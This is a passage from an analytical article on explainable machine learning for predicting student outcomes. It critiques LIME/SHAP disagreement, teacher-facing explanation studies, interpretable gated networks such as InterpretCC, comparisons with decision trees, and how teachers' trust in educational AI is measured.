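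The interviewers may also have described the courses to teachers incorrectly. They apparently said that numerical analysis had many videos and few quizzes, and that geomatics had the reverse. But the paper's list of courses shows about nine quizzes per video for numerical analysis and about four for geomatics. If so, 11 teachers judged the charts against a false description, which might help explain why they chose so differently for the two courses.

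### Eighteen teachers with ideas

At the end of each interview, the researchers showed the teacher the features whose importance had changed most between the two courses and asked how they would use this information. Eighteen of the 21 teachers (86%) suggested at least one way to improve the course, such as reordering the material, spreading problems more evenly or shortening videos. Swamy and colleagues conclude that the output is useful for course design even though teachers don't think the explainers agree.

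The 86% shows that the teachers found the output suggestive, not that the output was correct, because an experienced teacher can get an idea from almost any list of features. In one example, the researchers listed the time students took per correct quiz answer late in the course as a sign of failure. Several teachers inferred that the late quizzes went straight to hard questions, and proposed adding easier review questions first. They may be right, but students might also have slowed down because they were tired or because one question was badly worded, and the chart can't distinguish these possibilities. Shorter videos and better-spaced problems are also common advice that teachers can give without a neural network.

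A better test would have given half the teachers features picked at random. If 86% of that group had also come up with ideas, the explanations would have added nothing. This seems quite likely, since the teachers hardly noticed the corrupted chart. Nobody tried the proposed changes on a course, and Swamy and colleagues leave measuring their effect to later work.

A suggestive chart can still be useful. A teacher who uses it as a reason to review the week 9 quiz risks little, because the review will show whether the quiz is too hard. The risk is much greater when the chart concerns one student and the teacher acts on it without checking.

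### How much of the disagreement is real

Some of the conflict arises because LIME and SHAP measure different things. LIME estimates a slope, or how the prediction would change if a feature changed a little, while SHAP estimates how far this student's value moved the prediction from a baseline. Suppose a network treats every extra problem attempted as a good sign, and a student has attempted very few. LIME's value is positive because one more problem would raise the prediction, and SHAP's is negative because the low number pulled the prediction down. Both are right, but LIME's bar would be green and SHAP's red. This could account for some of the opposite signs in the EPFL courses, though Swamy and colleagues did not check.

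In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists, 24 of whom knew that raw scores from different explanation methods are not comparable. The data scientists said that methods disagree when they differ on the top features, their order or their direction, and 21 had often run into this at work. Krishna and colleagues then showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 25 people, most of whom had used such methods. In 86% of responses, participants either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know how to decide. If specialists have no principled way to choose between conflicting explanations, teachers are unlikely to do better.

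Part of the gap also comes from default settings. LIME's default limit of ten features was applied to a record of 110 features over several weeks, so nearly all the scores were zero, and the order of the tied features is meaningless. SHAP has no such limit. Swamy and colleagues kept the default to make their work easier to reproduce, and acknowledge that it made LIME's explanations sparse.

But the limit can't fully explain the disagreement. One of Krishna and colleagues' datasets, on criminal defendants, had only seven features, so a limit of ten would change nothing. They compared six explainers on a neural network trained on this data, and 10 of the 15 pairs gave negatively correlated rankings for some defendants. The disagreement was similar or milder for logistic regression, which suggests that simpler models are easier to explain consistently. LIME and KernelSHAP did agree on photographs,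 where their rankings of image regions had a correlation of about 0.90.

Swamy and colleagues also suggest that explanations may work better for individual students than as course averages. An average can hide that late quizzes hurt one group of students and had no effect on another, and a teacher who knows the student can compare an individual explanation with what they have seen. Individual explanations would probably be more useful, but they would not make the explainers agree, since Krishna and colleagues found that explainers disagree about individual predictions.

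A more optimistic reply is that explainers agree more when the model predicts better. In *Exploring the Relationship Between Feature Attribution Methods and Model Performance*, Silva, Silva and Nonato (2024) trained neural networks on two small datasets, of 269 and 132 students. They saved copies of each network throughout training and applied nine explainers to every copy. Agreement among the explainers rose with AUC, and the rank correlation between agreement and AUC was above 0.8 in most comparisons. The researchers recommend using an explainer only when the model's AUC is at least 0.8.

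This advice is sensible because a half-trained network has few stable patterns to explain. But a good AUC is clearly not enough. Swamy and colleagues told teachers that their networks had a balanced accuracy of at least 90%, which implies an AUC of 0.8 or more, and the explainers still disagreed. Some of the agreement among Silva and colleagues' nine explainers may also come from their similarity, since six of them calculate how sensitive the output is to each input.

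### Looking for the right answer

Even if explainers agreed completely, they could all be wrong in the same way. To check them properly, researchers need a case where they already know which features matter.

*Evaluating the Explainers* tested three explainers against an instructor's map of which weeks of a signal-processing course build on which. The researchers trained networks to predict how well students would do on the assignments in weeks 5 and 9. Week 5 depends on material from week 4, and all three explainers gave week 4 some weight. Week 9 depends on weeks 5 and 6, but here their explanations differed, and LIME missed the connection. LIME's explanation may still have been faithful, because the network could have relied on recent activity and ignored the earlier weeks.

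*A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education*, a doctoral thesis (Swamy, 2025), includes a test on artificial data for which the researchers knew which features determined the answer. LIME's top five features matched the true ones 64% of the time on average, compared with 52% for SHAP and 92% for Integrated Gradients. The results varied a lot between runs. They also measure agreement with the data, and a network can learn something slightly different.

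The thesis shows that problems can arise in training, before anyone runs an explainer. Swamy's group trained the same kind of network five times on the same course, changing only the random numbers that set its starting weights. All five predicted passing about equally well, but the time spent on videos in week 10 had an importance of 0 in one network and 0.34 in another. Rerunning the explainer with different random numbers made much less difference. So even a perfectly faithful explanation might describe an effect of the random starting weights. A teacher wants to know about the student, but an explanation only describes how one network predicts the student's result.

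In interviews for the thesis, 15 learning scientists considered three cases in which two sources disagreed about a student. When the sources were teaching assistants, the interviewees' trust stayed about the same as the disagreement grew. When the sources were two equally accurate models with exactly the same reasons, trust fell. One participant expected models to be more consistent than people, which seems reasonable when the models have had the same data. The thesis proposes networks that restrict which inputs they use, so they need no separate explainer.

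Other researchers still use explainers but rely only on the results that different explainers agree on. Lu, Rajendra and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Machine Learning for Student Performance Prediction*, studied 244 student records from a university data structures course, each with 42 scores in chronological order. They generated explanations after every score from the fifth to the last, as an instructor would see them during the semester. One explainer was a version of SHAP. The other, DiCE, searches for small changes to a student's scores that would turn a predicted fail into a pass. If both identify the same assignment, the instructor should start with that one.

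Agreement between two such different methods is a reasonable filter, but Lu and colleagues caution that it doesn't show that the assignment causes failure. Scores on neighbouring assignments tend to rise and fall together, which they note can mislead both kinds of explainer. When the two explanations for a student have nothing in common, the instructor chooses one, which brings back the original problem for the students whose cases are least clear.

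Checks like these are still unusual. *Explainability in Educational Data Mining and Learning Analytics*, a review of earlier reviews, reports that no publication it covered discussed how to measure the quality of an explanation.

### Turning SHAP values into rules

Despite these problems, some developers now use explainers to decide what help a student gets. *Localized Actionable Explainability* describes a system that uses SHAP to find the strongest risk factor for each online learner who may drop out and sends a matching message. If another explainer ranked a different factor first, the learner would get a different message.

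Parsaeifard, Imhof and colleagues (2025), in *Detection of Disengagement from Voluntary Quizzes*, extended this idea by building a set of rules. They used logs from 565 students in 42 courses over four semesters at a distance-learning university. Once a student opened an optional quiz, the system created one record per day, labelled "engaged" if the student submitted the quiz that day and "disengaged" otherwise. This definition of disengagement is very narrow, since a student who opened a quiz on Monday and submitted it on Sunday counted as disengaged for six days.

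The researchers trained several kinds of model on three semesters and tested them on the fourth. A neural network did best, with a balanced accuracy of 91%, tied with a method that combines many decision trees. They then calculated SHAP values for the network and defined three kinds of behaviour:

- Erratic: the SHAP values for the student's activity counts, taken over mornings, afternoons and evenings, add up to less than zero.
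- Delayed: the SHAP value for the number of inactive days is negative.
- Irregular: the SHAP values for the average gap between actions and for the variation in those gaps add up to less than zero.

Students who are both erratic and delayed are at high risk, those who are only one of the two are at medium risk, and those who are only irregular are at low risk. Each level comes with suggested help, such as a weekly study plan for high risk and badges or reminders for medium risk.

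| Risk level | Records in the test semester | Of these, the network predicted disengagement |
|---|---|---|
| High | 2,013 | 2,011 |
| Medium | 1,578 | 1,234 |
| Low | 84 | 6 |
| None | 4,915 | 3 |

Most of this close match follows from arithmetic. SHAP values add up to the difference between the prediction and a baseline, so when the largest groups of values are negative, the prediction has to be low. The table compares the rules only with the network, so a teacher can't use it to judge whether the student is really erratic or delayed.

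The names are also misleading. In the paper's plots, low activity counts get negative SHAP values. An "erratic" student is therefore one who did little, and could be someone who logs in briefly at eight every evening. The paper describes erratic students as having very different activity on weekdays and weekends, but the rule doesn't compare the two. A study plan meant to create a routine would not help a student who already has one.

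The irregular category is also flawed, because its name contradicts its SHAP values. In the training data, gaps between actions varied more on days when students did not submit, so the paper describes irregular students as having highly variable gaps. But in the SHAP plot, greater variation pushes the prediction towards submitting. The average gap and the variation in gaps are strongly correlated, so an explainer can divide the credit between them in several ways, and here it gave the variation the opposite sign to the one expected. As a result, a student with very even gaps could have their predicted chance of submitting lowered for irregularity.

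The rules inherit the problem and make it worse by using only the signs of the values. Suppose a student's prediction is 0.30 below the baseline. One explainer might assign −0.31 to inactive days and +0.01 to activity counts, so the student would be classified as delayed and at medium risk. Another might assign −0.20 and −0.10, so the student would be classified as high risk. The same student, scored by the same network, would get a reminder in the first case and a study plan in the second. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026), which used data from outside education, found that neither LIME nor SHAP was entirely correct about the direction in which changing a feature moves a prediction. Parsaeifard and colleagues used only SHAP, so nobody knows how many students would change category under another method. They acknowledge that the suggested help has not been tested with students.

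The same study included a more readable model, a single decision tree, which had a balanced accuracy of 89% and an AUC of 0.94, against 91% and 0.96 for the network. The tree recognised 83% of the disengaged records and the network 85%, a difference of roughly 70 out of about 3,600. The tree was at most eight questions deep, so a teacher could follow every step that led to a student being flagged. A tree of that depth can have up to 256 endings, which makes it hard to read as a whole, but the path for one student would be exactly what the model computed.

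Parsaeifard and colleagues list thresholds for the most important features, such as 0.29 inactive days, and suggest that instructors can act on these for high-risk students without looking at SHAP. Because the system counts inactive days in whole numbers, a student crosses that threshold after one day without activity since opening the quiz.

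## Neural networks built to show which inputs they used

The decision tree that Parsaeifard and colleagues trained on quiz logs came within two points of their neural network's balanced accuracy, and it needed no explainer. If that result is typical, a school gains little from an opaque model and has to explain it. Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that it is typical when the data is structured and the features are meaningful. Structured data fits in a table with a row for each student and a column for each feature. A feature is meaningful if a person can make sense of its value, such as the number of quiz attempts, unlike the colour of one pixel.

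### Many good models, some of them simple

Rudin writes that on such data, deep networks and large collections of decision trees often do no better than logistic regression or a short list of rules if the developer prepares the data well. For example, three if-then rules about age and past crimes, found by an algorithm, predict whether someone will reoffend as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial program with more than 130 inputs that US courts use. In 2018 the organisers of a competition on credit data asked entrants to build a black box and then explain it, because they did not expect a readable model to do as well. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) presents a single decision tree that matches the black boxes on that data, with an AUC of 0.790.

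Rudin's explanation for such results starts with the statistician Leo Breiman's observation that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) defines the Rashomon set as all the models whose error on the training data is below a chosen threshold, such as the best model's error plus a small margin ε. Suppose a developer tests models on 400 students and the best model gets 80% right. The standard error of that figure is two percentage points, so the developer has no good reason to prefer that model to one that gets 79%.

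If the Rashomon set is large, it probably includes many models that compute nearly the same thing as some complex model. Simple models can often approximate complex ones, as a staircase with a few steps can follow a smooth curve, so at least one model in the set is likely to be both simple and accurate, though this isn't guaranteed. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) proves a version of this argument under stated assumptions.

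The set of models that predict about equally well tends to be large when outcomes are noisy, according to Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*. Suppose 100 students have identical logs and 70 of them pass. No model that uses only the logs can predict more than 70 of these outcomes correctly, however complex it is. Noise also makes complex models overfit, so developers have to choose simpler ones. Most predictions about students are noisy in this way. For example, a student may fail after a family crisis that the log doesn't record.

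But an accurate simple model may exist even if nobody has found it. CART, a decision-tree algorithm from 1984, picks one split at a time and never checks whether a different first split would have given a better tree. Rudin says that newer algorithms find small, accurate trees within seconds or minutes. A study that finds CART less accurate than a neural network therefore shows little about decision trees in general.

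The Rashomon effect also limits what people can learn from a readable model. Breiman used it to criticise statisticians who fitted one simple model and treated it as a description of nature, when another model might fit equally well and describe something different. If one short tree predicts failure from inactive days and another predicts it equally well from late quizzes, a teacher can read exactly why each tree flagged a student but cannot tell from either one why the student is struggling.

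### A gate in front of the network

Other researchers keep the neural network but limit which inputs it can use. *InterpretCC* (Swamy, Montariol and colleagues, 2024) puts a gate in front of a network so that only a few features, or a few named groups of features, reach the part that makes the prediction. The final version appeared at a machine-learning conference as *Intrinsic User-Centric Interpretability Through Global Mixture of Experts* (2025). The group tested the design on click logs from four online courses, using 45 weekly features from the first 40% of each course to predict which students would pass.

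In the simpler design, feature gating, a small network takes all 45 features of a student and gives each one a score a. The formula for the gate is

y = σ((a + g₁ − g₂) / τ)

where σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, g₁ and g₂ are random numbers, and τ, set to 1 here, controls how sharp the decision is. The random numbers make the gate try features it might otherwise ignore during training. Without them, a score of 2 gives y = 0.88 and a score of −1 gives 0.27. If the threshold is 0.5, the first feature goes through and the second does not.

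A yes-or-no decision has no slope for training to follow, a problem Pinto and Paquette also had with exact pattern matching. Swamy and colleagues make this decision when they calculate a prediction, but use the smooth value of y when they adjust the weights. They also add a penalty for each open gate, so the network learns to use few features. The network used about 10% of the 45 features, or four or five per student, and can pick different ones for different students.

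The second design, group routing, sorts the features into K named groups and gives each group its own small network, called an expert. The prediction is

Σ G(x)ᵢ · fᵢ(M(x)ᵢ), summed over the groups i = 1 to K

Here x is the student's data, M(x)ᵢ keeps only the features in group i, fᵢ is that group's expert, and G(x)ᵢ is the weight the gate gives the group. Suppose the gate gives "effort" a weight of 0.6, "proactivity" 0.4 and every other group zero. If the effort expert outputs 0.2 and the proactivity expert 0.5, the prediction is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.32. No expert receives the features in the other groups.

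People can group the features however they like, and Swamy and colleagues tried three ways. The first grouped features from the same research paper. The second used patterns from the literature on learning, such as effort, regularity and proactivity. For the third, they asked the language model GPT-4 to act as a learning scientist and sort the features. GPT-4 put about half of them into a single group called "interaction patterns", so a teacher learns very little from an explanation that names this group.

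### What a teacher would see

For one student, feature gating predicted failure using only the average time between two attempts at the same quiz and the total time spent on problems. The explanation included a graph of both features over the first four weeks. Group routing also predicted failure for a student, using only the proactivity group of features, which contains the number of videos watched from later weeks and the average delay before watching a new lecture.

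Both explanations are much shorter than the bar charts of LIME or SHAP, and a teacher could start a conversation with either. But the first does not show whether short gaps between quiz attempts counted against the student, as a sign of guessing, or in the student's favour, as a sign of persistence, so the teacher might give the wrong advice.

Another problem with the graph for group routing is that Swamy and colleagues averaged the group's features into a single proactivity score. Watching videos early indicates proactivity and a long delay indicates the opposite, so the two would partly cancel out in a plain average. They do not mention reversing the delay. Even if they did reverse it, the graph is a summary added afterward, because the expert inside the model does not compute this average.

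### Accuracy on four courses

The ungated network in the comparison is the kind that earlier work found most accurate on this data. All figures are balanced accuracy in per cent, averaged over three training runs.

| Course | Students | Ungated network | Feature gating | Groups by paper | Groups by pattern | Groups by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal processing | 4,012 | 82.8 | 90.8 | 82.4 | 82.3 | 84.9 |
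| Geomatics | 452 | 73.0 | 71.9 | 69.6 | 81.6 | 81.2 |
| Household water treatment | 2,438 | 73.9 | 82.9 | 78.3 | 72.3 | 75.1 |
| African cities | 5,643 | 74.9 | 77.8 | 69.9 | 72.1 | 71.0 |
| Average | | 76.2 | 80.8 | 75.1 | 77.1 | 78.0 |

The averages here are calculated from the rows. The paper's own averages for the ungated network and the first two groupings are half a point higher (76.7, 75.6 and 77.6), apparently because of an arithmetic error that doesn't affect the conclusion. Group routing did about as well as the ungated network on average, with large differences from course to course. The biggest gain, 8.6 points in geomatics, means getting only about four more students right, because Swamy and colleagues kept a tenth of each course for testing, which is about 45 geomatics students.

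Feature gating clearly improved results on two courses, signal processing and water treatment, and made little difference on the other two. Ignoring irrelevant features can reduce overfitting, which might explain the gains, but an additional test on the signal-processing course suggests another cause. In that test, which started from 97 features, the ungated network had a balanced accuracy of 65% and an AUC of 0.858. Four gated versions had higher balanced accuracy (71% to 77%) but lower AUC (0.78 to 0.82).

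So the gated networks were worse at ranking students but better at sorting them into passes and fails. That can happen when the ungated network's threshold is badly placed for a course that only 23% of students pass. Moving the threshold might have given the ungated network the same gain. The main comparison does not include AUC, so readers cannot tell how much of the eight-point gain came from the threshold.

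The result also depends on how the developers limit the number of features. When they phased in the penalty, the score rose from 71.9 to 81.1 for geomatics and fell from 82.9 to 77.6 for water treatment. These changes are about as large as the differences between gated and ungated networks. Overall, the evidence supports the claim that gating reduces balanced accuracy only slightly, if at all, on these courses, but it doesn't show that gating improves prediction.

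A neural additive model, or NAM, is a more readable design that trains a separate small network for each feature and adds up the results, so a person can plot how each feature affects the prediction and check the sum. It averaged 73.7 on the four courses, about 2.5 points below the ungated network. Swamy and colleagues did not test anything as simple as a decision tree or a plain regression on this data, though their abstract gives decision trees as an example of a readable method with limited performance.

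### What the guarantee covers

Swamy and colleagues describe their explanations as guaranteed to be faithful. They say the model supports statements that a student got a prediction "because and only because" of certain categories. The guarantee covers only the fact that the predicting network received the listed features and no others. LIME and SHAP don't guarantee even that, and they often differ on which features mattered.

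InterpretCC is only partly transparent because it doesn't show how the network combined the features. Rudin describes the same problem with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that influenced a network. In one example, the map for why a picture might show a husky looks almost the same as the map for why it might show a flute. When InterpretCC uses only two features, a developer could work out what the network does by trying many combinations of values, but the teacher's explanation doesn't include what the developer would find.

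The words "only because" are also too strong, since the gate uses every feature to decide which ones to let through. Suppose the gate learned to let quiz speed through only for students who had stopped watching videos. The predicting network could then learn to treat the presence of quiz speed as a sign of trouble, and it would in effect be using video watching, which the explanation doesn't list. A teacher who tried counterfactual simulation would wrongly conclude from the explanation that watching more videos would change nothing, when it might change which features pass the gate and so change the prediction.

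Nobody has shown that InterpretCC does this on the four courses. Developers could check by changing real students' unselected features and counting how often the prediction changes. Swamy and colleagues tested faithfulness on artificial data, where they knew which features determined the right answer. The features the gate selected matched those about 95% of the time, compared with 87% for the additive model, though the uncertainty ranges overlapped. That test measures whether the model found the right features, so it would not detect information leaking through the gate.

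### Fifty-six teachers and four students

Swamy and colleagues recruited 56 teachers through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, to evaluate the explanations. The teachers compared four models on the signal-processing course: two versions of InterpretCC, the additive model, and a self-explaining neural network (SENN), which forms its own concepts from the features during training. For each of four students, the teachers saw every model's prediction with a short text and a graph, and rated each explanation from 1 to 5 on five criteria.

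| Criterion | What teachers rated | Feature gating | Group routing | SENN | Additive model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | Helps to understand the prediction | 3.88 | 3.53 | 3.30 | 3.25 |
| Trustworthiness | Helps to judge whether to trust the model | 3.78 | 3.36 | 3.64 | 3.28 |
| Actionability | Helps to give the student feedback | 3.77 | 3.37 | 3.25 | 3.08 |
| Completeness | Has enough detail | 3.67 | 3.10 | 3.76 | 3.18 |
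| Conciseness | Has no unnecessary detail | 3.68 | 3.72 | 2.82 | 3.13 |
| Overall | Average weighted by importance to teachers | 3.78 | 3.41 | 3.38 | 3.20 |

Feature gating was the clear favourite overall, and its lead in actionability is the most relevant result for a school. Group routing scored about the same as SENN, which is surprising because the groups were meant to give teachers familiar concepts. Teachers may find "time spent on problems" easier to use than "proactivity".

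Swamy and colleagues report that feature gating beat both older designs significantly on every measure except completeness. The trustworthiness result looks doubtful, because the gap between feature gating and SENN is 0.14 points. Even if all of the roughly 200 ratings of each model were independent, the standard error of that gap would be about 0.09, so the gap falls short of the usual threshold for significance.

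Some of the preference probably comes from how the explanations were presented. The text for SENN listed entries such as "Concept 3 (-0.21)" with no description of the concept, next to a chart covering 180 combinations of feature and week. The additive model's graph included five inputs chosen because they had the least effect. The feature gating explanation had two plainly defined features and a line graph. Swamy and colleagues acknowledge that they had to process the output of the two older designs heavily, and that their presentation may have influenced the ratings.

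The teachers were not told whether any prediction was right or how accurate the models were. Their trustworthiness ratings therefore can't be used to judge whether their trust was calibrated, since a persuasive explanation of a wrong prediction could have scored just as well. They also gave no feedback to students, so the actionability scores reflect only how actionable they expected the explanations to be. The median teacher finished in 22 minutes, less than a minute and a half for each of the 16 explanations.

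The study included no opaque model explained with LIME or SHAP, so it can't show that teachers prefer a built-in explanation to a post-hoc one. It also drew on only four students from one master's-level course, while many of the participants taught at other levels.

### Surveys and comparisons that favour complex models

Contrary to Rudin's argument, some reviews treat a loss of accuracy as normal for interpretable models. In *Trustworthy Intelligent Education*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026) conclude that models with built-in interpretability often perform worse. They give no measurement of the loss, and in the same section they include KAN2CD, an interpretable model that estimates which skills a student has mastered, because it kept its predictive performance.

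Paz (2025), in *A Leakage-Aware Data Layer for Student Analytics*, lists accuracies of 75–82% for earlier dropout models that used activity in learning software, and 82–87% for later deep networks trained on sequences of clicks. These ranges come from different studies of different students, so we can't tell from them how much the type of model contributed. The highest range in the list, 88–95%, is for models with richer information about students' backgrounds and courses, which suggests better features may matter more than a more complex model.

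*Towards Responsible and Trustworthy Educational Data Mining* (Hooshyar, Kikas and colleagues, 2025) compares seven kinds of model on data from the same 453 Estonian pupils. The models used a grade 3 assessment of motivation, memory and study strategies to predict the pupils' results on the national maths test in grade 7. The paper groups the methods as "symbolic" and "sub-symbolic", but these labels don't correspond to transparent and opaque. The symbolic group includes a random forest of 100 trees, which nobody can read as a whole, and the sub-symbolic group includes logistic regression.

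The table sorts six of the models by how readable they are. Their task was to identify roughly the weakest quarter of pupils in factual maths knowledge.

| Model | Readable? | AUC | Share of weak pupils found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | Yes | 0.73 | 48% |
| Rule list | Yes | 0.69 | 32% |
| Logistic regression | Mostly | 0.75 | 32% |
| Random forest | No | 0.78 | 16% |
| Neural network | No | 0.76 | 32% |
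| Network built from written rules | Partly | 0.79 | 68% |

The opaque models ranked pupils slightly better, but the decision tree found three times as many weak pupils as the random forest. The share of weak pupils each model found is a multiple of 4%, which suggests that the test set had only 25 weak pupils, of whom the tree would have found 12 and the forest four. With so few, an AUC has a standard error of about 0.06, so the study can't distinguish the models by AUC, except perhaps the best from the worst. When Hooshyar and colleagues divided the pupils at the average score instead, logistic regression had an AUC of 0.70 and the neural network 0.64. The type of model made no consistent difference on this data.

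The best result came from a network whose structure followed a theory. The researchers wrote rules stating that performance depends on cognition, metacognition (thinking about one's own thinking), motivation and what the pupil had learnt during the assessment, and that each of these depends on particular measures. The rules set the network's initial connections, and training adjusted the weights. The trained network found 17 of the 25 weak pupils. It also contained a unit that matched nothing in the theory. The researchers named this unit "thinking level and information processing" after training, based on the inputs it relied on, so the label needs the same scrutiny as any post-hoc explanation.

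This study also illustrates Rudin's claim that people can find and fix mistakes in models they can read. The published weights of the logistic regression imply that more attentive pupils do worse and that girls do better. But the decision tree links low attention to weak results, and the explanation of the neural network implies that boys do better. Both contradictions would disappear if the software had treated weak pupils as the positive class, which would reverse the sign of every weight. A reader can spot this from a list of weights, and would also see that the model relies on gender, which a school might not accept.

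### Predicting what students know

Knowledge tracing, which predicts whether a student will answer the next question correctly, has a longer history of competition between readable and opaque models. The classic method, Bayesian knowledge tracing, assumes that a student either has a skill or does not, and updates the probability after every answer. Suppose the probability is 0.40, a student with the skill slips 10% of the time, and one without it guesses correctly 20% of the time. After a correct answer, the probability becomes

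(0.40 × 0.90) / (0.40 × 0.90 + 0.60 × 0.20) = 0.36 / 0.48 = 0.75

If students who lack the skill have a 15% chance of learning it at each step, the probability that the student has it rises to 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.15, or about 0.79. A teacher can check the arithmetic and dispute any of the four numbers that go into it.

Deep knowledge tracing replaces this with a recurrent neural network, which summarizes everything the student has done in a long list of numbers and updates the list after each answer. Girard, Pinto and colleagues (2025), in *RegKT*, say the method is popular because it is more accurate and doesn't need assumptions about how knowledge is structured. *Faster, Cheaper, More Accurate* (2026) also reports that deep knowledge tracing improved on the Bayesian method, but notes criticism that its predictions are inconsistent for students in similar states of knowledge.

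Deep models do seem to be more accurate here, and *StanBKT* (2026) cites research that credits their advantage partly to handling many skills together. A deep model can use a student's practice with fractions to help predict their answers on ratios, while the classic method treats each skill separately. A readable model that linked skills might close some of the gap, and researchers are trying several compromises. BKTransformer, which *StanBKT* describes, uses a neural network to set the parameters of the Bayesian model. Girard and colleagues constrain a deep model with item response theory, which explains each answer by the student's ability and the question's difficulty.

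More complex models do not always perform better. In *Faster, Cheaper, More Accurate*, specialised knowledge-tracing models outperformed large language models, which are far bigger and harder to inspect.

### Where a gap appears

The case for opaque models is strongest for raw video, audio and text. Rudin accepts that complex networks dominate computer vision and language, partly because there is little noise in these tasks. A photograph of a chair always shows a chair, so models can keep getting better at recognizing chairs, whereas a model of exam results would reach a limit. Engagement labels are much noisier than chair labels, which may limit how much a larger network improves predictions from classroom video.

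Rudin argues that even image networks can be made easier to understand without losing accuracy. One design classifies a bird by comparing parts of its picture with stored parts of training pictures, such as a typical sparrow's head, and adding up the similarities. It is about as accurate as the networks it is based on. A person can see which parts the model matched, but a network still computes how similar they are, so this design too is only partly transparent.

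The text results in *InterpretCC* show that the loss in accuracy depends on what the model has to leave out. On news articles, gating single words lowered accuracy from 89.9% to 85.7%, while routing groups of words to experts gave 90.4%. The experts were themselves language models, so the routing version kept its accuracy by staying opaque inside. On a table of 30 measurements from breast-tissue samples, feature gating reached 78%, against 90% for an ungated network. That task apparently needed more measurements than the gate let through, so a very sparse model can lose accuracy even on structured data.

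In knowledge tracing, a student's record may contain thousands of answers, and their order matters. Summarizing the record as a few weekly totals gives meaningful features but loses the order. Written rules can preserve some of the order, as the 13 gaming patterns do for short runs of actions, but no expert could write rules for every useful pattern that stretches over months.

Large samples have a similar effect. In Rudin's account, noise pushes developers towards simple models because complex ones overfit. More data reduces overfitting. A network trained on a million students can reliably learn many combinations of inputs, such as late quizzes mattering only for students who also skip videos, but one trained on 453 pupils mostly can't. A single school will rarely have enough students for this to matter, but a company that sells learning software to thousands of schools may.

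Rudin proposes that organisations introducing black boxes be required to report how accurate readable models are on the same problem. For an engagement model, that would mean testing a short decision tree, a regression and the opaque model on the same held-out students and comparing their AUCs. A school could then see how much accuracy it would lose by choosing a readable model. Few of the studies of student data described so far include this comparison.

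## Which explanations teachers trust

An accurate model is no use if teachers ignore it, so developers look for explanations teachers will trust. The earlier studies show the risk of relying on that trust. Teachers who compared charts from different explainers picked a deliberately corrupted one almost as often as they would have by guessing, and the 56 teachers who rated *InterpretCC* never learned whether its predictions were right.

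### Chemistry reasons and statistical reasons

In *The Impact of Explainable AI on Teachers’ Trust and Acceptance*, Feldman-Maggor, Cukurova and colleagues (2025) studied how 41 practising chemistry teachers responded to AI recommendations that came with different kinds of explanation. They measured how understandable the teachers found the explanations, how much they trusted the system and whether they accepted its recommendations. The study used a within-subject design, which compares each teacher's responses across the different kinds of explanation. This helps with a small sample, because teachers differ widely in how they feel about AI in general.

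The explanations fell into two broad types. Data-driven explanations describe the statistics behind a recommendation, and domain-driven explanations give reasons based on the subject and how people learn it.

Suppose a system recommends that a student practise finding the limiting reagent, the substance that runs out first in a reaction. The student has answered a question about 10 grams of hydrogen reacting with 40 grams of oxygen to form water. A data-driven explanation might be that this question contributed most to the recommendation, and that 78% of students with similar answers later did badly on the topic. A domain-driven explanation might be that the student compared masses instead of numbers of molecules, and so answered that the hydrogen would run out first because there were fewer grams of it. In fact the oxygen runs out first, because 10 grams of hydrogen need 80 grams of oxygen.

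The teachers found domain-driven explanations easier to understand, as one would expect, since most chemistry teachers have seen the mistake with grams many times. They can also check the explanation against the student's working, and they know what to teach next. They can't check the 78%, and it doesn't show them what the student misunderstood.

Understandability, trust and acceptance were all positively correlated, as the researchers' theory predicted. The theory extends Hoff and Bashir's 2015 model of trust in automation and holds that explanations affect trust through understanding. With 41 people, a correlation has to be above about 0.3 to be statistically significant, so the correlations were at least moderate if each teacher contributed one data point. But correlations can't show whether understanding came before trust. A teacher who already agrees with a recommendation may find its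 explanation clearer, and a teacher who likes AI may rate all three highly.

Feldman-Maggor and colleagues also found that teachers' views on pedagogy and the amount of work the system could save influenced adoption, though these have little to do with explanations. A teacher who wants the whole class to work through a problem together might reject a plan for individual practice even after fully understanding the reasons for it. The influence of saved work is more worrying, because a recommendation saves the same amount of time whether it is right or wrong, and a busy teacher may accept recommendations without particularly trusting them.

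Whether an explanation is domain-driven or data-driven is separate from whether the model is transparent or opaque. The 13 gaming patterns are both transparent and domain-driven, since they describe things students do, such as searching for the last hint. The rule about the distance between students' hands would be transparent but not domain-driven. An opaque model can also have a domain-driven explanation if a developer adds a program that turns its output into sentences about chemistry. Teachers might understand those sentences best, but the sentences could be unfaithful to the model. If the model recommended the practice because of how similar students had done, the sentence about grams would give a plausible reason that the model never used.

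The chemistry study gives developers good advice about wording, but a teacher's rating of understandability can't show whether an explanation is true. The advice may also be harder to apply to engagement. A chemistry teacher can check a claim about moles against a written answer, but has much less evidence for checking a claim that a student was bored last Tuesday.

### Measuring trust with a questionnaire

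Researchers mostly measure trust by asking teachers how far they agree with a list of statements. For example, *Shiksha Copilot* (2025) lists nine statements that the developers of a lesson-planning system asked teachers to rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Three of these are that the teacher trusts AI-based technology in their classroom, trusts its recommendations as much as a fellow teacher's, and will trust a tool more as they come to understand how it makes decisions.

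To rate that third statement, teachers have to predict their own reactions, which people often do badly. The statement also contains the theory that researchers want to test, so a teacher can agree with it because it sounds reasonable. None of the nine statements is about what the teacher would do if the tool made a mistake.

In *Learning Analytics for Personalization in Blended Learning Environments for Science Teaching*, a doctoral thesis from the Weizmann Institute of Science, Nazaretsky presents what the thesis describes as the first questionnaire for measuring teachers' trust in educational AI. Gatongi, Greene and Barua report in *Instrument Validation for Measuring Teachers’ Practice and Trust in AI-Based Educational Technology* that the developers collected views in teachers' own words, had experts review the draft questions and gave the resulting 25 statements to 132 high-school science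 teachers. The developers then used exploratory factor analysis, which groups questions whose answers tend to rise and fall together.

The groups, or factors, cover these subjects:

- the benefits that teachers expect from AI
- its lack of human characteristics
- its lack of transparency
- anxieties about using it
- teachers' confidence that they can use it
- the changes in teaching it would require
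- what would increase their trust
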